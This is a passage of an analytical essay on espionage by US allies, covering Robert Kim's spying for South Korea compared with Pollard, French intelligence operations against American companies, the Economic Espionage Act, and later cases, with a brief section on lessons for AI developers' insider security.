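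In November 1995, Kim's Navy office assigned him to translate at a meeting held to exchange information, where he met Baek. Ruder writes that Baek was frustrated by how slowly the Americans shared information and recruited Kim as a source. Pollard's grievance also arose from an official exchange of intelligence.

The FBI's evidence makes Kim look more like a volunteer. The Virginian-Pilot (1996), citing the FBI's affidavit, reported that agents searched his computer on 5 May 1996 and found a copy of a letter dated 24 January, in which he offered his services to Baek and a second South Korean official. But Kim wrote the letter about two months after meeting Baek, and what Baek said to him in between is unknown. Perhaps Baek complained about the Americans and Kim took that as a hint that he wanted help. Kim was also hoping for a job in South Korea, so he might not have meant only spying when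 he offered his services.

### Searching, printing and posting

Kim browsed the naval intelligence computer system, copied Secret and Top Secret reports, deleted their classification markings and printed them on the office printer. He mailed the pages to Baek in manila envelopes or handed them to him. Kim also suggested handing documents over at the church where he was an elder. Removing the markings might have made a stray page look harmless to a colleague, but it also made it hard for Kim to claim later that he had not known the reports were secret.

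According to the Defense Human Resources Activity, the documents included military assessments of North Korea and China, and American intelligence assessments of South Korean government officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Analyst Admits Spying for S. Korea in Plea Bargain* reports that Kim also passed classified data about a ship-tracking system.

Navy investigators put Kim under surveillance after learning of his contact with Baek, and worked the case with the FBI. Agents tapped his telephone, watched his mail, and hid a video camera in his office, which recorded him copying and printing classified files. Neither man took much care to hide the relationship. They often talked on the phone and went golfing together. Ruder, writing about a later case, says that spying for allies is especially hard to detect because those involved have legitimate reasons to meet. Kim had such a reason at the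 November meeting, but as a support engineer he had much less reason to stay in regular touch with a foreign attaché.

Senior Navy leaders learned of the planned arrest too early, so investigators rushed to arrest Kim before he could find out and escape.

### How long it lasted and how much he passed

Kim's spying probably lasted nine months, from the month of his letter until his arrest. The Los Angeles Times reported nine months, citing an FBI affidavit, and Ruder has him removing documents starting in January. The Defense Human Resources Activity says that he passed documents over five months, and The Virginian-Pilot, citing the affidavit for the agents' warrants, dated his spying from May to September. The five-month figure seems to cover only what agents saw for themselves, since they searched his computer and recorded an incriminating call in May.

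Ruder also says that investigators monitored Kim carefully almost from the start of his relationship with Baek, which gives them too much credit. More than five months passed between the November meeting and the May search, and Kim was apparently taking documents for about three of those months.

Agents intercepted more than 40 documents in the mail, but the plea bargain covered only seven, including any that Kim had tried but failed to deliver. Prosecutors had good reason to keep the list short, because a few documents are enough for a conviction and each extra one is another secret they may have to discuss in open court.

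Neither number is a total, because some of the envelopes never went through the post and Kim had probably sent others before anyone was watching. Baek may also have received the intercepted documents anyway. On 10 May agents heard him confirm on the phone that he had received "it", apparently a packet of classified papers. The agents may have copied some of the mail and sent it on so that the two men would suspect nothing. A court-approved search of Kim's office produced a list of documents he had passed, so investigators may know the true figure better than the public does.

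### Helping an ally, or a business plan

After his arrest, Kim insisted that he had gathered documents on China and the Korean peninsula to help South Korea, where he was born and his parents still lived, and that he had never meant to harm the United States. By his account, he was giving an ally information about its most dangerous neighbour that the Americans were withholding or slow to provide.

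*Espionage Is Forever A Factor* (Slavin, 1996), a USA Today report written just after the arrest, described unease between the United States and South Korea. The United States kept 37,000 troops in the South but had also begun talking to the North about its nuclear programme and sending it modest food aid. Many South Koreans were ambivalent about these contacts or hostile to them. The South Korean government therefore had reason to want to know what Washington believed about the North and what it was not telling Seoul.

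Prosecutors, however, said that Kim passed secrets to South Korea so that it would buy from his brother's company, according to *More Unequal Justice* (Masters, 1997), a Washington Post report on the sentencing hearing. (Pollard's supporters, who reposted the article, seem to have added the title.) Kim knew through his job that South Korea was negotiating to buy a ship-tracking system from the US government. FBI wiretaps recorded him and his brother, Young Gon Kim, discussing a multimillion-dollar system of their own. They talked about the "redevelopment" of the American system so that they could sell it themselves.

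Kim's lawyers replied that the company, COSCO of New Jersey, made ball bearings for South Korean tanks and had nothing to do with military computers. This answer is weak because a firm that made parts for South Korean tanks would already have had some connection to the country's defence business, and Kim could have supplied the knowledge of computers.

Kim also had personal reasons to please the South Koreans. He reportedly owed about $100,000 on credit cards. According to one press account, he had asked them to help him find a job with a South Korean intelligence or customs agency after he left the Navy. Ruder says Kim wanted to be a computer consultant to the South Korean navy. Investigators found no evidence that anyone paid him.

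Neither explanation alone fits the choice of documents well. Reports on North Korean forces fit Kim's story, and would have helped a software sale only by earning goodwill. But the American assessments of South Korean officials revealed what Washington thought of the people it was dealing with, not anything about the North. Governments keep such opinions secret from friends as much as from enemies. The data on the tracking system could have helped Seoul bargain with the US government, or helped the brothers compete with it. Kim most likely wanted both to help South Korea and to be rewarded for it.

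### What Seoul directed and what it accepted

The best evidence that the operation reached beyond Baek is his remark to Kim on a tapped line: "From the headquarters, many cables of praise come to me." If this was true, Baek was sending the material home, and his superiors valued it and encouraged him to get more. The remark is better evidence than Pollard's story about thanks from the highest levels of the Israeli government, because the FBI recorded it at the time, while Pollard's story relies on a prisoner's memory. But it is still only Baek's word, and handlers flatter their agents. He also did not say which headquarters he meant or whether anyone there knew where the reports came from.

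Evidence that Seoul directed the spying is much weaker. In Ruder's account, Baek recruited Kim out of his own frustration, not on orders. No salary or ranked list of requests like Pollard's has come to light in Kim's case. The golf and the open telephone calls also suggest that the attaché was improvising. The investigation found no wider conspiracy, and Kim's letter to a second official is the only sign that another South Korean in Washington was involved.

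The FBI could not get some of the evidence that would settle the matter. Any orders would have been in cables between Seoul and the embassy, and Baek had immunity. Because Kim pleaded guilty, prosecutors never had to set out all they knew at a trial. The public evidence indicates that the South Korean government probably accepted stolen American secrets and praised the officer who obtained them, but not that it set out to place or recruit an agent in US naval intelligence.

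That distinction offers limited comfort to someone deciding how far to trust an ally. A government that would never plan such an operation may still keep the information an eager officer brings home and praise him for it, which encourages him to bring more.

### The two governments' response

South Korea's embassy refused to discuss the arrest, but within two days Seoul was recalling Baek. The State Department (1996) called this "a cooperative step" that did not finally resolve the issue. It wanted further talks with the South Korean government, and information that would help prosecute Kim and establish what he had passed on. The recall was a small concession, since Baek's three-year posting was due to end that year.

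When Kim was sentenced the following July, South Korean officials had still not said publicly whether anyone senior had known of the arrangement or approved it. Unlike Israel, which claimed a "rogue operation," Seoul gave no account that it might later have to retract. The affair may have ended Baek's naval career, whereas Sella took command of an air base. Baek "took off his military uniform" over the affair, according to the title of a 2016 Korean article that Ruder cites.

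The US government wanted to limit the dispute. The White House spokesman, Michael McCurry, said the relationship could survive "any alleged wrongdoing by an individual", a phrase that blamed one person and did not mention the South Korean government. *Sue Terry* (Kang, 2026) reported that American prosecutors disclosed the names of South Korean intelligence officers in the later case against Sue Mi Terry.

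Officials were also fairly relaxed about the damage. An anonymous Pentagon official called it serious but did not think it would bring down the nation's security. Ruder rates the case strategically insignificant. He found that no American adversary gained from it, and that the Navy might eventually have given South Korea the information anyway. If so, Kim's offence was partly that he passed it on early, though it is hard to believe that the Navy would ever have shared the US government's assessments of South Korean officials.

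### Nine years in prison

Prosecutors first charged Kim under a lesser espionage provision with a maximum sentence of ten years. A grand jury then indicted him on charges that carried life in prison. On 7 May 1997 he pleaded guilty to a single count, which most accounts call conspiracy to commit espionage. Masters describes it more exactly as conspiring to gather national defence information. The count carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The Justice Department accepted the plea bargain because it had no evidence that he had been paid.

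At the hearing on 11 July, more than two dozen supporters filled the courtroom, and Judge Leonie Brinkema said she had received 30 to 40 letters asking for leniency. Kim apologised, especially to other Korean Americans. He admitted he had crossed a line but denied being a spy or an agent for South Korea. His lawyers called him politically naive and said Baek had manipulated him. Prosecutors asked for a nine-year sentence.

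Brinkema imposed the nine-year sentence and refused to reduce it for his community service. She called his proposal to use the church "horrible hypocrisy". She also rejected the claim that he had been manipulated, telling him he had known what he was doing. This settled his guilt but not who had first proposed the arrangement, since he could have been recruited and still known what he was doing.

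Kim served about seven years and left prison in 2004. Many South Koreans regarded him as a patriot whom their government had abandoned, and a Los Angeles Times headline that June, cited by Ruder, described them as "bitter" and rallying behind him. One of his brothers, by then a ruling-party member of parliament, thought the government had tried to help behind the scenes but had been "relatively passive" compared with Israel's, according to Israel National News. A group campaigning for Pollard claimed the reverse, saying that South Korea's ambassador had visited Kim every month while Israel's had never visited Pollard. Kim's brother and Pollard's campaigners each had a reason to make their own government look neglectful. Both may have been partly right, since South Korea's ambassador could have visited Kim regularly without his government pressing Washington to free him.

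### Why Pollard received life and Kim nine years

Pollard's supporters argued that the two men had committed virtually the same offence. Both gave classified documents to officers of a friendly state, but the charges and the quantities of documents were very different.

| | Pollard | Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Count admitted | Conspiracy to deliver defence information to a foreign government | Conspiracy to gather defence information |
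| Maximum sentence | Life | Ten years |
| Sentence | Life | Nine years |
| Period of spying | 17 months | Probably about nine months |
| Documents | More than 800 identified, plus about 1,500 summary messages | More than 40 intercepted; seven in the plea |
| Payment | Roughly $50,000 | None found |
| Time served | 30 years, then parole | About seven years |

Most of the gap between Pollard's and Kim's sentences came from their plea agreements. Pollard's agreement left the judge free to impose life, while prosecutors let Kim plead guilty to a charge that did not carry a life sentence. Judge Brinkema gave Kim nine-tenths of the maximum for that charge, so she was not lenient by that standard.

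Prosecutors could probably have insisted on the heavier charge, because Kim had delivered documents to a foreign officer. They said they did not because Kim had not been paid. They did not cite South Korea's status as an ally, and Israel's friendship with the United States had not saved Pollard. The volume of material also points towards a lighter sentence for Kim. Investigators identified about twenty of Pollard's documents for every one they intercepted from Kim, not counting the summary messages. They had also watched Kim at work for months, so they could be more confident that they knew what he had passed on.

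These differences justify giving Pollard a longer sentence than Kim more easily than they justify giving him life, even if his prison interview is counted against him. Kim's case shows that someone who spied for an ally could expect a substantial prison term even when he took no money and officials thought the harm was limited. It doesn't show what Pollard deserved, because Brinkema could not have given Kim more than ten years.

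## French intelligence and American companies

French intelligence spied on American companies as well as the US government, and two of its former chiefs later defended this in public. Pierre Marion ran the foreign intelligence service, now called the General Directorate for External Security (DGSE), in 1981 and 1982. *French Espionage*, a case study by the American corporate-intelligence consultant Nolan, quotes Marion's view that spying was essential for France to keep up with commerce and technology. Marion considered the United States a natural target because "while we are allies in defense matters, we are also economic competitors".

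Marion had spent most of his career at Air France, and then ten years as the North American representative of Aérospatiale, the state aircraft maker. According to Guisnel (2010), in *Décès de Pierre Marion, premier directeur de la DGSE*, an obituary in the magazine Le Point, he committed the service to economic espionage on behalf of French companies, and two later heads of the service, Pierre Lacoste and François Mermet, continued it. Marion admitted the practice on American television in 1991, nine years after leaving office, so his admission is better evidence of policy in the early 1980s than of later policy. He probably expanded an existing practice, since Nolan traces it to President de Gaulle in the 1960s.

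Some of Marion's stories call for caution. The Seattle Times' *Boeing Called A Target Of French Spy Effort* (1993) repeats his claim that a leak from the US Federal Reserve once let France's central bank make millions by selling dollars before a devaluation. The last formal devaluations of the dollar were in 1971 and 1973, when Marion was working for Aérospatiale, so he probably heard the story second-hand.

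Claude Silberzahn, who ran the DGSE from 1989 to 1993, is a better witness for the period that matters most. *France spied on commercial rivals* (Karacs, 1996) reports that he told the German broadcaster ZDF that his spies had passed business and technical information to French firms. He thought this was proper. He said the French state owned companies, so for decades it had both regulated the market and used its intelligence service to supply those companies with information. He refused to discuss particular operations. The two men's admissions therefore establish that France had such a policy, but not that any given story about it is true.

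### How stolen information reached French firms

Nolan describes microphones hidden in hotel rooms and listening posts on French mountain tops that intercepted telecommunications. French intelligence also recruited French citizens who worked, or were about to work, in the French offices of American firms, and encouraged others to take jobs abroad.

National service gave France a way to collect information from inside foreign companies. Young Frenchmen had to serve in the army, but graduates could work overseas instead under a Foreign Ministry programme. Some went to poor countries as doctors. Others worked for foreign companies and, according to Nolan, had to send home monthly reports on the technology and manufacturing processes they saw there. Statewatch's *France* adds that the DGSE offered military deferments to graduate students who found jobs with American high-technology firms.

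When American senators debated in 1993 whether the CIA should help business, Howard Metzenbaum asked which carmaker or steel company would get the information. France seldom had to choose, because it often had one leading firm in an industry and the government owned much of that firm. Nolan writes that companies had good reason to cooperate with the French intelligence service, since they received a share of what it collected.

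### Which operations the evidence supports

Most accounts of French spying come from American officials, many of them unnamed, or from the security staff of companies that thought they were victims. The table separates claims that French officials admitted, or that documents or courts established, from those that others have only alleged. "Merely repeated" means that no official, victim or document supports the claim.

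| Reported operation | When it happened | When it became public | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel-room searches in France | From about 1980 or earlier | 1991 | Attributed to companies and officials |
| Listening devices on Air France | No date given | By 1993 | Merely repeated |
| Recruits at IBM and Texas Instruments | Late 1980s | 1990 | Attributed to officials, partly conceded |
| Recruits at Corning | Late 1980s | Unclear | Merely repeated |
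| List of American targets | 1989 or 1990 | 1993 | Documented, then admitted |
| Source code copied in Palo Alto | July 1990 | 1990 | Theft documented, state role unproven |
| Rubbish collection in Houston | Spring 1991 | June 1991 | Collection admitted, motive denied |
| Attempt on the V-22 Osprey aircraft | Early 1993 | Spring 1993 | Attributed to officials |

### IBM, Texas Instruments and Corning

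In 1990 the French magazine L'Express disclosed that the DGSE had agents inside American computer firms. Time's *When Friends Become Moles* reported that US agents had found the evidence in late 1989 in the European branches of IBM, Texas Instruments and other electronics companies.

*Corporate Targets* (Carley, 1991), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a leak at Texas Instruments' plant near Nice, the headquarters of its European semiconductor business. An official there was giving French intelligence unusually sensitive technical information, which the service passed to Bull, France's state-owned computer maker. Two US government officials confirmed this to Carley, and one said that similar material had gone from IBM to Bull. According to L'Express, FBI agents waited until the French employees visited the United States to confront them. Some denied everything until the agents told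 them what they had handed over and where they were to meet their handlers. They confessed and lost their jobs.

Bull denied any involvement in espionage against IBM, and said its management knew of no data passed to it. The French embassy in Washington would not comment. But The Christian Science Monitor's *French Riled by US Claims Of Industrial Espionage* reported in 1993 that a "gentlemen's agreement" had settled the IBM affair and included a French promise not to do it again. In a press release that June, the embassy also referred to "an old intelligence case that was resolved some years ago with American officials", without naming the case or saying it was invented. The Monitor put the infiltration at IBM plants in the United States, which conflicts with the other accounts and is probably a mistake.

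Congressional auditors described a "Country B" whose agents stole from the European offices of three American firms. Their account matches this affair so closely that it is almost certainly about the same events.

The evidence for the claim about Corning, the glass and fibre-optics maker, is much weaker. Carley named Corning only among "probable targets" of foreign intelligence services in general. Decades later, the cybersecurity company Tarlogic wrote on its blog that French staff at Corning, IBM and Texas Instruments had become informants. Two officials confirmed the Texas Instruments case, but none has confirmed the claim about Corning.

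Peter Schweizer's *Friendly Spies*, published in 1993, brought such stories to a wider public. According to Time, the book accused companies and governments in South Korea, Japan, Canada, Germany and France of intensive espionage against American firms, and it included the French recruits at IBM and Texas Instruments. It also included the Japanese space agency, which used American lawyers to send NASA large numbers of freedom-of-information requests. Such requests are lawful, so a country's appearance in the book does not show that it stole secrets.

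### The target list and the Paris Air Show

In the spring of 1993, American newspapers obtained a 21-page French document that listed 49 high-technology companies, 24 financial institutions and six US government agencies as intelligence targets. It was unsigned, undated and stamped "Defense Confidential". The Seattle Times dated it to mid-1989 or 1990.

The French wish list ranked its items from one to three. It included research, test results and sales strategies from Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, which would help the European manufacturer Airbus. It also included stealth technology, rocket propellants and the V-22 Osprey, an experimental aircraft with tilting rotors. Another item was the instructions given to American trade negotiators, with a note that these would be useful even after the meetings. *French spies shop for trade secrets* (Doyle, 1993) reports that Carla Hills, the former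 US trade representative, was named as a priority target and had started carrying her briefcase to dinner.

The embassy first responded that nothing in the document showed that French government offices had released it, which did not deny that they had written it. Doyle reported in *Business spy war erupts between US and France* that the French authorities acknowledged soon afterwards that their spies had been instructed to conduct economic espionage in the United States in 1989 and 1990. A spokesman said the facts were out of date. At a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing that August, printed as *Economic Intelligence* (1994), the chairman said that the document's French origin had been confirmed.

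Senator John Warner suggested at the same hearing that junior people might have run the operation without their superiors' knowledge. This is unlikely, because Silberzahn, a former head of the service, defended the policy in an interview three years later.

The list does not prove that the French stole anything. At least 12 of the 49 companies suspected that the French had targeted them, and some had lost papers in France in odd circumstances, but seeing its name on such a list could easily make a company suspicious. Vincent Cannistraro, a retired CIA official, thought most of the DGSE's work in America was "mindless", since trade publications already carried nearly all the information. The Seattle Times thought the opposite, that most of the items would require covert work. Cannistraro could be right about an aircraft's specifications, but trade magazines don't print companies' bidding strategies.

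Hughes Aircraft, whose HS601 satellite was on the list, pulled out of that June's Paris Air Show. The Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace & Defense* reported that Hughes's chairman, Michael Armstrong, decided to withdraw after a CIA briefing, though he said the documents still had to be verified. The company had recently lost a satellite contract worth about $260 million to French competitors, and Armstrong called the CIA's warning "the last straw".

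French officials accused Washington of trying to sabotage the show, and the American embassy replied that more than 200 US firms would still be showing their products in Paris. The officials also pointed out that the list had leaked days before the US Army was to choose between an American training helicopter and a French-German one, and said the CIA needed new enemies to protect its budget after the Cold War. The French arguments may explain the timing of the leak, but they have no bearing on whether the document was genuine.

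### A promise to stop

French officials had a better reason to call the list out of date. According to Doyle, they said Silberzahn had met CIA director William Webster in January 1990 and the two services had agreed to stop spying on each other's government and commercial secrets. This is probably the "gentlemen's agreement" that followed the IBM affair. The agreement may have superseded the list if French intelligence drew it up in mid-1989, but if the list dates from later in 1990, the DGSE broke the agreement within months.

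American officials told reporters that the French did break it. The Monitor reported that in the spring of 1991 US agents followed six Frenchmen who were travelling across the country as engineers interested in protecting nuclear plants, and concluded that the men were really after stealth technology. France denied involvement.

Early in 1993 the FBI caught two French officials trying to obtain secrets about the Osprey from its manufacturers, and France recalled them. Doyle's report relied only on sources in American intelligence, which was then campaigning against French spying. But a recall can be checked, and the French authorities would have had good reason to deny a false report of one. The embassy's June press release said only that US agencies had confirmed that no investigation was under way at the time.

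### Rubbish bags, briefcases and aircraft seats

The best-known episode, though one of the least serious, took place in the spring of 1991 in River Oaks, a rich district of Houston. A guard saw two men throw bags of rubbish from outside an executive's home into a van. He wrote down the number plate, which belonged to the French consulate. Bernard Guillet, the consul general, told Carley that he and an assistant had been collecting grass cuttings to fill a hole that the consulate had dug for a swimming pool before a zoning dispute stopped the work. He called any suspicion of spying "ridiculous".

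The FBI suspected that the men wanted discarded business papers but found no breach of the law, since taking rubbish is generally legal. By 1993 the story had become more elaborate, and the Monitor reported that American agents had photographed the consul searching through the bags outside the homes of several executives. Guillet's explanation is hard to believe, but nobody has shown that the bags held a company document or that one reached a French firm.

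The evidence for searches of hotel rooms is much stronger. According to Carley, an American sales team went to Paris a little before 1981 to offer Air France a device for improving its aircraft. There were only five copies of the paper that set out the device's costs and the team's negotiating strategy. An Air France official asked questions that showed he had read it, then admitted it. Marks on the copy he returned showed that it had been made from the American team leader's copy. The American company's security director said that a hotel maid working for French intelligence had taken the document while the team leader was out for the evening, copied it and put it back. Air France did not respond to Carley's questions.

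Boeing's head of security, Richard Blay, told the Senate committee in 1993 that the company's people had been compromised "to a great extent" in French hotels. When asked, he said he meant in the past and didn't know about the present. Statewatch mentions American businessmen who lost prototypes of a "smart pen" from a Paris hotel room. Former CIA director Robert Gates also said the French went through visitors' briefcases. No French official admitted to any particular search, but the reports come from named people at different organisations, and the Air France story includes physical evidence.

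Doyle and Nolan offer little evidence that French intelligence hid microphones in Air France's first-class seats. Doyle wrote that businessmen had heard warnings about them for years, and Nolan mentions bugs on aircraft without saying which aircraft or who found them. Neither identifies a device, a date or a passenger whose secrets leaked. The warnings don't show that the microphones existed, though they may have been sensible advice, since anyone can listen to a conversation on a plane.

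There is better evidence of American and British interest in the same airline. Fortune (2016) reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart made Air France an early target in their work on intercepting phone communications in flight. Air France called the report "erroneous" and said it did not allow voice calls on board.

ZDF's programme on Silberzahn also claimed that the French had used stolen American equipment to monitor test flights of the Boeing 747-400 and had given the data to Airbus. Karacs thought this might help explain Airbus's advanced fly-by-wire controls. But the Airbus A320, which introduced those controls to mass-market airliners, first flew in 1987, a year before the 747-400.

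### The engineer in Palo Alto

Only one of these cases, that of Marc Goldberg, led to a conviction. Goldberg, a French engineer, worked for Renaissance Software, a Palo Alto start-up that wrote risk-management programs for banks and had just over twenty employees. In late June 1990 he gave notice that he would return to France in mid-July. He had never worked late before, but he now began coming back to the office in the evenings.

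The company's president, Patrick Barkhordarian, grew suspicious, and on Saturday 7 July he set the computers to record what every user did and the copying machine to record any tape copies. Goldberg came in the next day, copied the company's source code to tape with eight commands, and photocopied papers that had almost nothing to do with his job. When Barkhordarian confronted him at his flat, Goldberg had already packed his suitcases. He handed over a stack of papers and a blank tape. Police arrested him that night at San Francisco airport as he tried to board a flight to Paris.

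Goldberg pleaded guilty to two felonies in March 1991. The judge suspended a one-year jail sentence and ordered 1,000 hours of community service. By May, Goldberg was allowed to serve the last 400 hours in France.

Nolan believes the French government was behind the theft. Goldberg had come to America under the Foreign Ministry's national-service scheme. The French government paid him throughout, and he filed monthly reports on Renaissance. His previous American employer belonged to Thomson-CSF, a largely state-owned electronics group. After the arrest, the French consul in San Francisco tried to get the charges dropped, and the embassy sent a note to the State Department. The consulate later said the incident had nothing to do with the French government.

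None of this proves that the French government ordered the theft. Consuls help citizens in trouble, and many young Frenchmen did their national service at foreign companies. Goldberg could have copied the code to impress his next employer or start a business. But the monthly reports are troubling regardless of who was behind the theft, because an employee who already writes home about his company's products could easily go on to send the product itself.

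### What the losses came to

The billions of dollars in GAO's 1992 testimony also cover the Soviet Union and Israel, and GAO gave no separate amount for France. The U.S. Senate's *Countering Industrial Espionage in the Post-Cold-War Era* (1992), in the Congressional Record, reports that an IBM vice-president put his company's losses alone in the billions, but the same speech blamed German intelligence for some of them. Companies that wanted protection had no reason to underestimate their losses. At the 1993 hearing, Mark Lowenthal of the Congressional Research Service proposed asking business leaders to specify their losses and the effect on their competitiveness. Boeing, a first-priority target, could not say whether it was "chasing an illusion", because American agencies had told it so little.

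### France accuses the CIA

In February 1995 France accused five Americans of economic espionage in Paris. Four were CIA officers working under diplomatic cover and the fifth was a part-time contract employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Downplayed by CIA, Paris Incident Has Wide Impact* (1995). French counterintelligence identified the contract employee first and found the others by following her. Their task was at least partly to learn how firmly France would hold its position in trade talks on telecommunications and television, including its wish to limit American television programmes. The Nation's *The Spying Game* reported that they had tried to bribe the staff of senior politicians, including the prime minister's.

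The State Department called the first report in Le Monde "unwarranted", which a Los Angeles Times (1995) editorial described as less than a ringing denial. By October, American officials were privately admitting that the operation had gone wrong and that the CIA had suspended almost all its work in France as a result. This account is about as well supported as the recruitment at Texas Instruments, and rather better supported than most of the charges against France.

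France had its own reasons to publicize the expulsions. Allies normally send each other's spies home quietly, but Prime Minister Édouard Balladur was running for president and caught up in a wiretapping scandal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans* pointed to a deeper grievance, that American intelligence had cost France several billion dollars in contracts. Inter Press Service cited reports that the CIA had exposed French bribes in a $1.4 billion Brazilian contract and a $6 billion Saudi one, and that American companies then won both.

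American officials distinguished their own spying from France's. Gates had said the CIA would not penetrate foreign firms to benefit their American competitors. Learning a government's negotiating position, or exposing a bribe, is different from handing Texas Instruments' designs to Bull. But the French list also covered trade negotiators, so the two countries were partly doing the same thing. American firms also gained when bribes were exposed, whether or not that was the purpose.

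### The Economic Espionage Act

Goldberg's case went through a county court because no federal law fit it well. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told senators in February 1996 that the bureau had abandoned some investigations for the same reason, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Seeks New Laws to Fight Economic Spying*. He gave the example of an American carmaker whose foreign partner had passed the carmaker's secret data to another foreign company. Freeh was testifying at a joint hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1996) and a judiciary subcommittee, which were considering bills from Senators Arlen Specter and Herbert Kohl. Auditors described the five unnamed allies at the same hearing.

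Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act that October, creating two crimes. Economic espionage, in section 1831 of the federal criminal code, is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent. Ordinary theft of trade secrets, in section 1832, need not involve a foreign government, but prosecutors must show that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the theft would harm the owner. When the law was new, economic espionage carried up to 15 years in prison and up to $10 million in fines, according to RCR Wireless News' *Author Says U.S. Needs to Open Eyes to Espionage*.

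The Act defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. A person can commit the offence by copying or communicating a secret without permission, so an engineer who describes a method to his government from memory can be guilty. The Act makes no exception for allies. An employee who knowingly gave designs to Bull, a state-owned company, would very likely have been guilty of economic espionage had the law existed in 1989.

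The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 came too late to apply to any French operation described here. Major and Oleson (2017) report in *Espionage Against America* that 85 per cent of the economic espionage cases that had led to criminal charges since 1996 involved spies from Asian countries, with China the most active. Their list also includes Taiwan, South Korea and India, so prosecutors have brought cases involving friendly countries. But the figure doesn't show how many cases involved friendly countries, or whether governments or rival companies were behind them. It also doesn't show that European allies had stopped spying, because American prosecutors can arrest few people when a service follows the French pattern of recruiting its own citizens in offices in its own country.

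### French collection since the 1990s

Public evidence of French spying on American companies becomes scarce after the mid-1990s. Silberzahn's interview concerned his own years in office, and ZDF's suggestion that the DGSE was probably still targeting Boeing and Texas Instruments was a guess. The evidence does not show whether France stopped, whether it moved to computer intrusion and got better at hiding, or whether American counterintelligence became too busy with China to complain about France.

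France's interest in American technology has not faded. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, describes a French policy of building sovereign military AI and becoming an alternative supplier to countries caught between the United States and China. In June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France's domestic intelligence service would replace software from the American company Palantir with a French product (Molle, 2026, *French spy service drops Palantir in favour of French company, says Lecornu*). Neither policy is evidence of spying, since a country can build its own industry with its own engineers, and distrust of a foreign supplier is a reason to do so. But the rivalry between allies that Marion described now extends to AI, and the French state is again both a customer and a promoter of the firms that would gain.

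### Why AI developers resemble these companies

An American AI developer has more in common with Texas Instruments or Renaissance Software than with the Office of Naval Intelligence. It hires foreign nationals for their skill, and most of them need no security clearance. Its staff at offices in allied capitals live under another government's laws. Its source code and model weights are mostly unclassified. A commercial rival would be able to use a stolen method immediately, unlike a stolen report on the Syrian air force, which is useful mainly to a government.

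Companies also have a commercial reason to keep quiet that government departments lack. Thomas Faught, a businessman who testified at the 1993 hearing, described an American firm whose product was being copied in a large Asian market. The firm hoped Washington would do "not very much", because a dispute might cost it more than the copying did. An AI company with customers or investors in an allied country could stay silent for the same reason, which would leave the government with too favorable a view of that ally.

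The French recruits resemble allied insiders more closely than Pollard or Kim did, because they were citizens of a friendly state working openly for an American organisation that knew their nationality. One company's security director told Carley that French intelligence officers regularly visited its French employees, especially those who had served in the military. The officers appealed to their patriotism and asked about business plans and research projects. But the director knew about the visits because the employees had told him. Approaches that employees reported never became scandals, so the known cases overstate how often employees who are approached give in, though nobody can calculate by how much.

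A government AGI project could avoid some of these weaknesses. It could keep allied scientists at sites in the United States, away from intelligence officers who might visit them at home, and vet them in a way that IBM never could. But it would probably begin with people, code and methods from private companies, and it could not recover any secrets those companies had already lost.

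## Other cases up to 2026, and what can be counted

Friendly governments have also received American secrets in cases much less famous than Pollard's or Kim's. In other cases, an American offered secrets to a friendly government, but the FBI found out before any harm was done. The first four people in this table appear in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a Pentagon-sponsored study of 209 US citizens who spied or tried to.

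| Person | Recipient | Access | Who began it | How found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Lalas | Greece | Communications officer at US embassies | Unclear | Greek diplomat's slip | 14 years in prison |
| Ben-Ami Kadish | Israel | Army weapons engineer | Israel | Unclear | $50,000 fine |
| Michael Schwartz | Saudi Arabia | Navy officer in Riyadh | Unclear | Unclear | Lost commission and pension |
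| Lawrence Franklin | Israel, partly through lobbyists | Pentagon Iran analyst | Disputed | FBI surveillance | Over 12 years, later cut to ten months outside prison |
| Ahmad Abouammo | Saudi Arabia | Twitter media manager | Saudi official | FBI inquiry | 42 months in prison |
| Ali Alzabarah | Saudi Arabia | Twitter engineer | Saudi official | FBI inquiry | Charged, but fled |
| Jonathan and Diana Toebbe | Offered to Brazil | Navy nuclear engineer and his wife | The Toebbes | Brazil passed on the offer | Over 19 and over 21 years |
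| Nathan Laatsch | Offered to an unnamed friendly state | Defense Intelligence Agency computer specialist | Laatsch, allegedly | Tip to the FBI | Charged in 2025 |
| Sue Mi Terry | South Korea | Former CIA analyst at think tanks | South Korean officer, allegedly | FBI surveillance | Case to be dropped after 12 months |

### Agents who served a friendly state

Greece, a NATO ally, had the longest-serving agent of the group. By Herbig's dates, Lalas began spying in 1977, while in the US Army, and American agents arrested him in May 1993. By then he had moved to the State Department, where he handled communications at embassies, including the one in Athens. A Greek diplomat in Washington gave him away by revealing to an American official that he knew the contents of a secret cable from Athens. A more discreet ally might have kept Lalas in place for years longer. Herbig could not establish whether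 Lalas had volunteered or been recruited.

Kadish worked at Picatinny Arsenal, an Army weapons centre in New Jersey. From 1979 to 1985 he borrowed between 50 and 100 classified documents from its library and took them home, where Joseph Yagur, later Pollard's handler, photographed them in the basement. The documents covered nuclear weapons, a modified F-15 fighter and the Patriot missile. Kadish received small gifts and some meals.

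Prosecutors did not charge Kadish until April 2008. American investigators had known Yagur's name since 1985, so either they missed his other agent for more than twenty years or they found him and waited. The judge, William Pauley, said he had heard no explanation for the delay. Kadish, by then 85, pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as an unregistered agent of Israel and paid a fine. He died in 2012. His sentence was the mildest in any of these cases, probably mostly because of his age and the time that had passed.

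Franklin's case is harder to classify. He was a Pentagon analyst who thought the government was too soft on Iran. He told two employees of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, about classified deliberations on Iran policy, apparently hoping they would take his views to the White House. He also met an Israeli diplomat. DW's *Is Israel spying on US?* (2026) reports that Israel and AIPAC deny that he passed secrets to Israel through the group.

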